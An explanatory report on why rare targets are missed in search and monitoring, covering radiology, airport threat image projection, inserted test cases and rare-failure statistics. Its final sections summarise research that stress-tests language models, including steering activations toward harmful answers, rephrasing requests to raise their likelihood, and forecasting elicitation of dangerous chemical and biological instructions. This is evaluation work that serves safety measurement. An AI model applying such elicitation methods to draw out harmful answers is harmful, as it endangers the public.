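An observer who misses 90% of the targets may not be negligent, because that miss rate produces the fewest errors when misses and false alarms are equally bad. In 10,000 pictures with 100 targets, an observer who kept the criterion at zero would miss 16 targets and raise 1,571 false alarms. An observer with the best criterion would miss 90 and raise about 5, for a total of 95 errors instead of 1,587. Someone who always answered "no" without looking would make 100 errors, so at this prevalence the search is hardly worth doing unless a miss is worse than a false alarm.

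In most safety work, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is 50 times as bad, the best observer at 1% prevalence misses about 25% of targets. The miss rate rises as targets become rarer. At one target in 10,000 pictures, the same observer should miss 95%, and a miss would have to be 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm to bring the rate back to about 25%. Observers' behaviour also depends on the consequences they feel themselves. An operator whom colleagues blame for every needless stop, and who will probably never meet a serious failure, has reason to set a stricter criterion than the public would want.

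People shift their criterion less than is ideal under the formula. Fleck and Mitroff's averages for participants without the correction key give a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, and a criterion of 0.59 at 50%, 0.99 at 10% and 1.37 at 2%. The criterion rose by 0.78 from the highest prevalence to the lowest, while the ideal rise is ln(49)/3.7, or about 1.04. The ideal rise would have produced a miss rate of about 41% at 2% prevalence, instead of 31%. These estimates are rough because there were so few false alarms, but psychologists have found the same tendency in other tasks and call it "sluggish beta".

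Concern about misses can't explain a sluggish shift by itself. In the formula, the weight given to misses relative to false alarms moves the criterion by the same amount at every prevalence, so it changes the starting point but not the size of the shift. Another possible explanation is that participants didn't know how rare the targets were. Fleck and Mitroff told them only that prevalence would be high, medium or low, and somebody who believes one picture in 20 contains a tool will report a tool more readily than somebody who knows it is one in 50.

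Raising the value of a target should loosen the criterion. Consistent with this, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent report in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. Other remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in their 2007 study, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved the detection of rare targets was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. A remedy that only loosens the criterion must raise false alarms, because people can reduce both misses and false alarms only if they see better or search more thoroughly.

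A more promising method is to have participants pick the object most similar to the target in every picture, whether or not a target is there. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments in which this greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. The result is consistent with all three explanations, since participants can't answer "no" out of habit, give up without choosing an object or reject everything. But someone still has to decide which of the chosen objects are real targets, and that decision could bring back the strict criterion.

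### Feedback and expectations

Participants need some way to learn that targets are rare, so many experimenters tell them after each picture whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more in experiments with this feedback than in experiments without feedback, although the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Psychologists call this tendency to widen a category when its members are rare *prevalence-induced concept change*. Cox suggests that people who see few targets and get no feedback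 suspect they are missing some, and so become more willing to report one.

Feedback can't be essential, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found a large effect. But they had warned participants that targets would usually be very rare. The two results fit together if people respond to how common they believe targets are, whether they learn this from feedback or from instructions. Consistent with this, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, gave participants exaggerated reports of missed targets in a mammogram task, and participants became so ready to report a cancer that the usual pattern reversed.

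Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments that give feedback on every decision may overestimate how much rarity harms operators of automation, who seldom get such feedback. But the feedback operators do get is one-sided, because they soon find out when they have stopped the line unnecessarily but may never hear about a failure they missed. This probably teaches them that failures are rare and reports are usually wrong, which favours a stricter criterion for reporting a failure.

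### Newly trained airport screeners

Students who search for tools in return for course credit have little reason to care about a miss. In a 2013 paper, Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners, who were about to search bags for a living. The screeners searched five sets of simulated bags for guns, knives and bombs, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in the first three sets and the last, but half did in the fourth.

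Screeners detected more threats in the fourth set, so training had not made them immune to the low-prevalence effect. They also did better in the last set than in the first three, which suggests that a burst of frequent threats can help for a while. But screeners got feedback only in the fourth set, and they all saw the sets in the same order, so the improvement could also come from the feedback or from practice. A control group with five sets of rare threats would have helped to separate these explanations.

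These screeners were also new to the job. Experienced screeners may search more efficiently, but they have also had years to learn to expect harmless bags. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifted. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect among expert mammographers in a working clinic.

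### Below one target in 100

Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected have a target prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few are below 1%. If one picture in 10,000 contained a target, a participant who spent three seconds on each picture would need about 167 hours to see 20 targets.

Mitroff and Biggs avoided this limit by using data from a mobile game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. So many people played it that even extremely rare items appeared often enough to analyse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared in less than 0.15% of searches, and players found those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs report that detection closely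 followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92).

The comparison is weaker than in the laboratory because the rare and common items were different objects. Players had less practice at recognising the rare ones, some of which may have been harder to see. The figures also refer to how often each item appeared, not how often a bag contained anything illegal. A player may have been alert to guns and still have missed an item they had seen only once. Similarly, a plant may have some fault every week but a particular fault only once in 20 years, so that fault is both rare and unfamiliar to its operators.

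Predictions of field performance depend heavily on the shape of the relation between prevalence and misses. The 2005 miss rates fit a logarithmic curve quite well. They rose by 9 percentage points between 50% and 10% prevalence, or about 13 points per tenfold drop, and by 14 points between 10% and 1%. If each further tenfold drop also added 14 points, participants would miss 58% of targets at a prevalence of one in 10,000. Caruso and colleagues, however, found a roughly straight-line relation between the shift in criterion and the difference in prevalence, measured in percentage points. Only one percentage point separates 1% from zero, so a straight line through the 2005 miss rates at 10% and 1% prevalence predicts a miss rate of only 32% at one in 10,000.

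The game data and the ideal-observer formula, in which the criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds against a target, both favour the logarithmic curve. Neither justifies much confidence in the 58%. Detection fell far more steeply in the game than in the 2005 experiment, so a curve fitted to one would be badly wrong for the other. The logarithmic line also can't hold indefinitely, because at 14 points per tenfold drop it reaches 100% at one target in ten million. At that rate most operators never see a target, and their expectations depend on training and hearsay. We can learn little about such operators from experiments on prevalence, and the first-failure effect becomes the better guide.

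### From still images to running machines

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts baggage screening, where a bag stays on the monitor until the screener decides, with vigilance experiments, where signals come and go. Monitoring automation is mostly like the vigilance experiments. Operators don't answer "no" to a series of pictures, so they can't press the wrong key out of habit, and they have no single search to abandon. If the low-prevalence effect depended on such slips and on quitting searches early, it should largely disappear when people monitor a continuous display.

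Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction online in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. Some participants searched still displays of 24 letter-like shapes, each shown for six seconds. Others watched 24 shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target. In both conditions, a target was present in either 40% or 10% of the six-second periods. With moving shapes, participants missed about 57% of the more common targets and 63% of the rarer ones. The effect was similar with still displays, and it recurred in a second experiment in which each person searched for a common and a rare target at once.

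Becker and colleagues propose that rarity raises the threshold an object has to exceed before a person looks at it more closely. This would cause misses in both still and moving displays, even if nobody ended a search early. They had no eye-tracker, so they couldn't rule out that participants looked away more often when targets were rare. The sample of 193 participants was also too small to establish that the effect is equally large in both kinds of display.

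Even the rarer targets came once a minute, 4,800 times as often as in Craig's estimate of one signal in 80 working hours. Because both rates in the experiment were artificially high, the small difference between 57% and 63% gives little idea of what happens in a control room. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulated camera-surveillance task in which participants saw two threats in two hours and failed to detect them correctly about 45% of the time. The task is closer to real guard duty, though threats were still far more frequent than in Craig's estimate.

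Paavola and Moore (2025) had lifeguards in mind, who have to notice when a swimmer stays under water. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, participants watched 8 to 20 grey discs fade in and out and had to report any disc that stayed faint for too long. They could recognise a target only by watching it over time, as with a gauge that has stopped moving. Participants did worse when the probability of a target was 25% than when it was 75%, although a 25% probability is not rare.

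Half of the participants also had to respond to red circles that flashed now and then, a task modelled on a practice among lifeguards. The gap in miss rates between rare and common targets narrowed, but only because people missed more of the common ones. Looking at the gap alone would therefore have suggested that the extra task worked.

These experiments did not include automation. In 2017, Kunar and colleagues ran experiments in which people searched mammograms with a computer aid that marked suspicious areas. People missed more cancers when cancers were rare. The aid helped them find the cancers it marked, but when it failed to mark one, they were more likely to miss it than people who had no aid. An unmarked cancer is a silent failure, so the result resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues studied.

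It could also be a rational response to prevalence. Suppose 1% of mammograms contain a cancer, and the aid marks 90% of those and 10% of the healthy ones. Only one in 892 unmarked images then contains a cancer. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the reader's sensitivity is 2, and the reader and the aid make independent errors, a reader using the best criterion for unmarked images misses 67% of the cancers in them, compared with about 25% without the aid. But for marked images the best criterion is so lenient that the reader misses only 4%, and the overall miss rate falls from about 25% to 10%.

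A reader who behaved this way would be using the aid as well as possible, but would look complacent to anyone who counted only the aid's failures. Better automation fails less often, so a rise in the miss rate may come from trust in the machine, from the rarity of its failures, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers could compare two groups. One would check an aid that overlooks a cancer in one image in 1,000, and the other would search without an aid through images of which one in 1,000 contains a cancer.

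## Test cases inserted into real work

Participants in most experiments on rarity knew they were in an experiment and that missing a tool or tumour would hurt nobody. Researchers and employers can measure misses in real work by inserting test cases. Pigeau and colleagues did this at NORAD by adding simulated aircraft to the operators' live displays.

The tester disguises a known target as ordinary work and sends it to an operator by the usual route. The tester then intercepts the operator's response before anyone acts on it and scores it as a hit or a miss. The tester can also insert cases known to be normal to measure the false-alarm rate.

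The share of inserted cases that operators catch also gives an estimate of how many real failures occurred:

real failures ≈ real failures caught ÷ share of inserted cases caught

Suppose inspectors on a production line catch 30 of 50 inserted defects (60%) and 90 real defects in the same month. The line then produced about 150 real defects, and the inspectors missed about 60 of them. This estimate is sound only if real and inserted defects are equally hard to find.

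### Fifty cancers in a working clinic

Evans and colleagues ran their study in the breast-screening service of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, with 14 radiologists who had 5 to 30 years of experience. Robyn Birdwell, the radiologist on the research team, chose 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Screening had caught some of the cancers at the time. The original reader had reported other mammograms as negative, but Birdwell could see the tumour in retrospect. The normal cases came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

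The team gave each case a fictitious name, identification number and date of birth (keeping the true year), and attached a suitable medical history. Over nine months they slipped the cases into the batches that radiologists read some hours or days after the women's appointments. Each case was read only once, by one of the 14 radiologists, who decided whether to recommend further tests. The team made sure that no case could receive an official interpretation. Radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report were told that the case was a test, but those who reported a cancer as normal were not. None of the radiologists reported having recognised an inserted case as foreign to the normal workflow.

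Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, which is good evidence that the signs were visible to an expert. Each of the other eight was found by at least one of the six, but this is weaker evidence. If each reader had only a 30% chance of finding a particular cancer, at least one of the six would still find it 88% of the time.

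The difference in misses is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the clinic's miss rate, about 19% to 44%, excludes the laboratory's 12%. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

Calculated from the four rates, the criterion was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and sensitivity was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. The difference in criterion is about three times its standard error, and the difference in sensitivity is about 1.4 times its standard error. These standard errors are somewhat too small because they treat every reading as independent. The radiologists almost certainly required more evidence to report a cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory. They may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic, but 100 cases are too few to establish this.

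Wolfe notes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the team had not chosen the cases to measure overall performance, so the 30% does not measure how many cancers the hospital misses. He also suggests that low prevalence might account for roughly half of the cancers that screening misses. That estimate rests on the assumption that prevalence causes the difference between the clinic and the laboratory.

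### Prevalence or the setting?

The radiologists who read at 50% prevalence were also in a laboratory, knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting for a result. Evans and colleagues reply that any rival explanation would have to account for people missing more cancers when they believed they were doing their real job. Motivation should have reduced misses. They also point out that the pattern of more misses and apparently fewer false alarms matches the results of laboratory experiments on prevalence.

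This reply leaves out the harm a false alarm does. A needless recall in the clinic frightens a healthy woman and takes up an appointment. In the laboratory neither mistake affected a patient, and a reader may have been more embarrassed to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. In the formula for the best criterion, giving false alarms a tenth of their former weight relative to misses has the same effect as multiplying the odds of cancer by ten. Readers who cared less about needless recalls would therefore have missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms at any prevalence. Interruptions and time pressure in the clinic could also have added misses.

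The difference in readers is a smaller problem. The researchers picked the six laboratory readers at random from those available, without looking at their earlier results. These six had done 41% of the clinic readings, and they showed the same pattern when analysed alone, though with less statistical power. To check whether memory had helped, the researchers left out any case that a radiologist had already seen in the clinic, and the results hardly changed.

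Evans and colleagues argue that the ideal comparison, in which only prevalence changes, is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if cancers made up even 10% of their clinic cases. A laboratory study at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 mammograms to include the 50 cancers, and each reader would need about 150 hours to read them at the pace of the laboratory session.

A less ambitious comparison is feasible, however, because at 10% prevalence the same 50 cancers need only 500 mammograms, or about 15 hours of reading. If laboratory readers missed many more than 12% of cancers under those conditions, the evidence that prevalence affects misses would be much stronger. Evans and colleagues also suggest inserting cases among women whom the clinic has already recalled for further examination. Cancer is much more common in that group, so the high-prevalence and low-prevalence readings would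 both take place in real work. But radiologists examining recalled women are doing a different job from screening, with different information.

### How accuracy can stay the same while misses rise

David Gur and colleagues had already varied prevalence in a laboratory study published in 2003. Fourteen readers looked for lung nodules, interstitial disease and collapsed lungs at five levels of prevalence, from 28% down to 2%. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that overall accuracy did not change detectably. This result does not necessarily conflict with the one from Boston, because the two studies measured different things.

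Gur's measure was the area under the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the two bell curves of signal detection theory are equally wide,

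area = Φ(d'/√2)

The criterion does not appear in this formula. A reader with a sensitivity of 1.8 has an area of 0.90 wherever the criterion lies:

| Criterion | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 12% | 27% | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 10% | 0.90 |

A reader who moves from the upper row to the lower one misses more than twice as many cancers, even though they can still rank images by suspicion equally well. A hospital acts on the decision to recall a patient, so it needs to know the criterion as well as the area. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake identity cards, participants caught a smaller share of the fakes when fakes were rare. Their ratings showed that prevalence had affected their criterion much more than their ability to tell fakes from genuine cards.

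In their 2007 reanalysis, Gur and colleagues found that readers became more confident that disease was present as it became rarer. Evans and colleagues cite this as consistent with a criterion shift, but the shift is in the wrong direction, so it supports them less than they imply. When the prevalence of nodules fell from 21% to 2%, the average rating rose from 52.6 to 57.6 for images with a nodule and from 15.4 to 20.1 for images without one. Similar rises in both groups leave the ranking of images largely unchanged, which helps explain the stable area. But if readers had recalled every patient above a fixed rating, they would have missed fewer nodules when nodules were rare.

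A faint shadow may look more suspicious after a long run of clear lungs. Readers may also have expected more disease than they were seeing and rated doubtful images higher to compensate. A confidence rating has no consequences and may not match the decision a radiologist would make about a patient, so these data do not rule out a stricter criterion in the clinic. But they show that lower prevalence does not always make experts more reluctant to see disease.

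*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared radiologists' recall decisions in the laboratory with the original clinical decisions. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. The researchers had enriched both sets, so the mix of cases differed from ordinary screening. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there.

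This is hard to reconcile with the Boston estimates, in which sensitivity was higher in the laboratory, although that difference was uncertain. One possible reason is that the 2008 comparison considered both cancers found and healthy women cleared, so radiologists could miss more cancers in the clinic and still do better overall if they raised far fewer false alarms. The choice of cases could also matter. Doctors know about many cancers only because a reader in the clinic found them, and a set with many such cancers would make the original readings look good. Inserted cases avoid this bias because the tester knows the answer before the reading being scored.

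### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports routinely insert test cases using *threat image projection*, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's belongings. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), the software selects a threat, chooses a position and an angle, and merges the two images. It has to adjust the threat's colour and brightness to the materials the threat overlaps, and process both images the same way so that their edges match.

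Screeners know that the system exists but not which bags it will alter. A screener who sees a threat presses a button. *Overcoming Hurdles in Translating Visual Search Research*, by Clark, Cain and colleagues, explains that feedback appears immediately if the threat was fictional, so that nobody detains an innocent passenger. The screener therefore never has to decide whether a gun is real before reporting it.

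The Boston researchers inserted cases slowly to avoid changing prevalence, but airports want to raise it. They use fictional threats to keep screeners alert, to score them, and to give them feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Under European Union rules, many airports require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

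Published hit rates are high. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%, and the rate was 88% at the European airport they examined. But a hit rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a screener who reported every bag would score 100%. Airports could estimate false alarms from ordinary work, because real threats are so rare that nearly every unaltered bag a screener reports as containing a weapon is a false alarm.

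Recognisable fakes could also inflate the hit rate. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 altered images from the airport. The screeners judged 24% to have visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. They judged 26% to show something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats the software had placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats it had placed in a bag.

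Even if screeners caught every one of the 34% of images rated unrealistic, they must have caught (88 − 34)/66, or about 82%, of the rest. The miss rate for realistic images would therefore be at most 18%, compared with 12% for all images. This limit accounts only for flaws the raters could identify. Some flaws may help screeners without their being aware of them, and few screeners have seen a real bomb on an X-ray, so they may not know what a realistic one looks like.

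The result is still very different from the 2006 tests at Newark airport, where screeners failed 20 of 22 tests in which undercover agents tried to carry weapons through. Those agents were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, and 22 tests at one airport are a small sample. But a person hiding a weapon chooses where to put it, whereas the software often places threats implausibly. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the airport hit rate probably overstates detection of real threats and is better suited to comparing screeners. They support that use with evidence that screeners who detect more projected threats also do better in certification tests.

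One way to improve realism is to prepare whole images of bags with threats in advance and discard any that look wrong. This works only where the screener cannot see the actual bag, because the image would not match it.

### How many test cases the work can absorb

Inserting targets into real work makes targets more common. The 50 cancers inserted in Boston over nine months raised prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. These figures imply roughly 7,000 real mammograms with about 21 real cancers, so inserted cancers outnumbered real ones by more than two to one.

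Evans and colleagues consider this rise in prevalence too small to affect the result. They are probably right that nobody noticed it, because each radiologist read about 500 real mammograms and only three or four inserted cancers. But in the 2005 experiment with photographs of tools, the miss rate rose by 14 percentage points when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%. If it rises that much with every tenfold drop, radiologists working at the usual 0.3% would have missed about 37% of these cancers instead of 30%.

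The problem grows as real failures become rarer. If a tester wants *n* inserted cases, the real failure rate per operation is *r*, and inserted cases may be at most *k* times as common as real failures, then

operations needed = n / (k × r)

At *k* = 1, which doubles the prevalence, inserting 50 cancers would take about 16,700 mammograms. At the same *k*, inserting 50 failures would take 500,000 operations of a machine that fails once in 10,000.

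Pooling results across operators makes the monitoring time manageable in some jobs. At Craig's estimate of one signal in 80 working hours, inserting 50 signals at that rate takes 4,000 hours of monitoring, which 100 operators complete in one 40-hour week. But hardly any operator gets more than one or two signals, so the tester learns the group's miss rate and almost nothing about individuals. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use inserted cases to assess individual radiologists. At the rate they used, one radiologist would need about ten years to read 50 inserted cancers.

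High prevalence distorts the measurement less if the test cases are permanent. A screener who cannot tell fictional guns from real ones responds to both in the same way, so the hit rate for fictional guns also applies to real ones while the airport keeps projecting threats. That rate would poorly predict detection if the airport switched the system off, or at a workplace that had never used such a system.

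### Seeding errors in AI output

An employer could use the same method to measure how well people review the output of an AI system. When Dissanayake and colleagues planted silent defects in code, participants knew they were in a study. A software company could instead plant defects in some of the changes a coding agent proposes during normal work, and record whether reviewers catch them.

Such a test would change the prevalence of errors very little if the agent already makes mistakes often. If 5% of its changes contain a serious error, planting 50 defects in 5,000 changes raises the share only to about 6%. The method therefore suits present-day agents that make errors fairly often better than it would suit a nearly perfect one.

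Scoring would be harder than in a clinic. The Boston team knew that its 50 normal mammograms came from women who had remained free of cancer for at least two years, but a company cannot be sure that an ordinary change is correct. A reviewer who rejects an ordinary change may have raised a false alarm or found a real error that nobody planted. A reviewer may also reject a change with a planted defect for an unrelated reason, so the company would have to record the reason for each rejection.

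The planted defects would also have to resemble the agent's mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted defects but only 40% of the agent's errors, because the engineers made the planted ones too obvious. If the reviewers catch 90 real errors, the company will estimate that the agent made about 113 and that 23 got through, when it actually made 225 and 135 got through.

Reusing real errors that were discovered after release would help, as the Boston team did with cancers that an earlier reader had missed. These errors would probably still be too easy on average, since errors that nobody has found can't be included. The agent could also reveal the test if a reviewer asks it to explain a line that it did not write.

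### Consent, safety and trust

Covert testing can be done with participants' consent. The 14 Boston radiologists gave written consent to a prospective study that the hospital's ethics board had approved, but the researchers did not tell them which cases were tests. This respects people's right to refuse and keeps each test case a surprise. However, people who know they may be tested could work more carefully than usual, and the study would then underestimate the normal miss rate. The notices could have strengthened this effect. The published rates imply that radiologists correctly reported 35 inserted cancers and wrongly reported 10 normal cases, so each would have received about three notices in nine months.

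The safety of an inserted test depends on how much time passes between the operator's decision and its effect. A radiologist's reading of a mammogram goes into a report that a research team can intercept, and missing an inserted cancer harms nobody because no patient is waiting for that result. Reactor operators and pilots act on the machine directly. A fake warning could lead them to shut down a healthy system or distract them from a real fault, so such tests are better run in a simulator.

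Inserted test cases can also harm patients and inconvenience passengers. If inserted cancers make radiologists more willing to report disease, some healthy women will have needless further tests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* argues that researchers should not freely manipulate clinical practice to shift radiologists' criteria, and should first show in the laboratory that an intervention works. At an airport, the equivalent effect is a few more bag searches, which are much easier to justify.

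Operators' trust probably depends most on what the employer does with the scores. The Boston researchers treated the whole practice as a single observer, so nobody could use their result to blame an individual radiologist. Airports score individuals, and chance alone will make some good screeners fail. Suppose screeners must detect the threat in at least 80% of 50 test images. A screener whose true detection rate is 88% has about a 3% chance of failing. Of 500 such screeners, about 16 would have to retrain after each round of testing.

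Unrealistic images make this worse because they give screeners reason to see the score as a measure of how well they spot fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect that screeners would find the hit rate fairer and more motivating as feedback if fewer images looked false. They also warn that screeners whose jobs depend on the score may learn to search for the software's mistakes instead of for weapons. This is a security risk because a real bomb has none of those mistakes.

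## Calculating rare failure rates from accelerated tests and models

The most direct way to find out how often a machine fails is to run it under field conditions and count the failures. If a machine fails with probability *p* per trial, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. Showing that a machine fails less than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials if none of them fail, or about 474,000 if one does.

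In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that fully automated cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that automated cars do no worse on injuries would take only about 4 million miles without one.

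These figures assume that the car stays the same throughout, although developers keep changing the software. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also objects that the calculation uses only the car's miles. Developers take many precautions that give them some confidence in the car before it drives anywhere, so the contributor would ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Counting the earlier evidence can reduce the mileage required, but only if that evidence is sound, unlike Boeing's analysis of MCAS before the 737 MAX carried passengers.

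The same bound applies to operators, but each trial is an automation failure rather than an operation. An operator who catches all 20 failures in an experiment could still have a true miss rate of 14%.

Experimenters who leave rare failures to chance may get none. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had small language models call a software tool that failed at random, at eight rates from one call in 5 to one in 10,000. The tool never failed at the three lowest rates, so Mao forced failures in a separate run. Researchers can use forced failures to study the response to a failure, but not to estimate how often failures occur.

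### Weighting the failures

*Importance sampling* saves trials by testing mostly in conditions where failures are common. The tester then weights each failure by how likely its conditions are in the field compared with the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × f(x)

w(x) = probability of x in the field ÷ probability of x in the test

Here *x* is the situation in a trial, *f(x)* is 1 if the machine fails and 0 if it works, and the sum runs over all *n* trials.

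Suppose a warehouse robot misreads labels mainly in strong glare, which affects one operation in 1,000. A tester runs 2,000 operations, half of them in glare. The robot fails 40 times in glare and never in ordinary light. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 4 in 100,000 operations. Without the added glare, the tester would have needed about a million operations to see 40 failures.

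This estimate depends heavily on the absence of failures in ordinary light. A failure there would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single one would have raised the estimate from 4 to 104 in 100,000. A thousand trials without a failure in ordinary light show only that the failure rate there is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 75 times the estimate. The tester therefore needs some other reason to believe that the robot hardly ever fails in ordinary light. Importance sampling saves a lot of work only when somebody already knows roughly which conditions produce the failures.

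Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the method to driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test, and weighted the results using data on ordinary driving. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A 100,000-fold speed-up would reduce 275 million miles of testing to 2,750. However, the weights are accurate only if the model of ordinary drivers is accurate, and such a model has the least data on the rarest manoeuvres.

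Newer work applies importance sampling to language models, which generate words partly at random and so can answer a question safely thousands of times before giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

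To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates broadly matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer the original could give, because the estimate would otherwise miss some of them. The researchers ensured this by mixing some of the original model's behaviour into the unsafe version.

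Plain sampling could not check the lowest estimates. For one request, the method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 harmless answers show only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answer, where the method would be most useful. Rephrasing a request sometimes raised the estimated probability from about one in ten million to more than one in four, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often users will get a harmful answer.

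Another method divides a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. They start with a random set of prompts, keep those that produce the worst answers, and generate new prompts near them whose answers are at least as bad. They then repeat this with a stricter threshold. If one prompt in ten passes at each of five steps, the event has a probability of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, but each step only requires finding one-in-ten events. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

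### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure in situations that the test includes. A developer may also want to know about the worst of the millions of situations that the test leaves out. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from a small set of test queries. They use each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability is usually higher among a million queries than among a thousand, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises fairly regularly with the number of queries.

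The method converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the ten highest-scoring queries, it fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extends the line to larger numbers of queries. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the worst query's −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−4.5, or about one in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of about one in 2,400.

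Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

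The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a geometric average of at least 3,000. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which queries are in the test.

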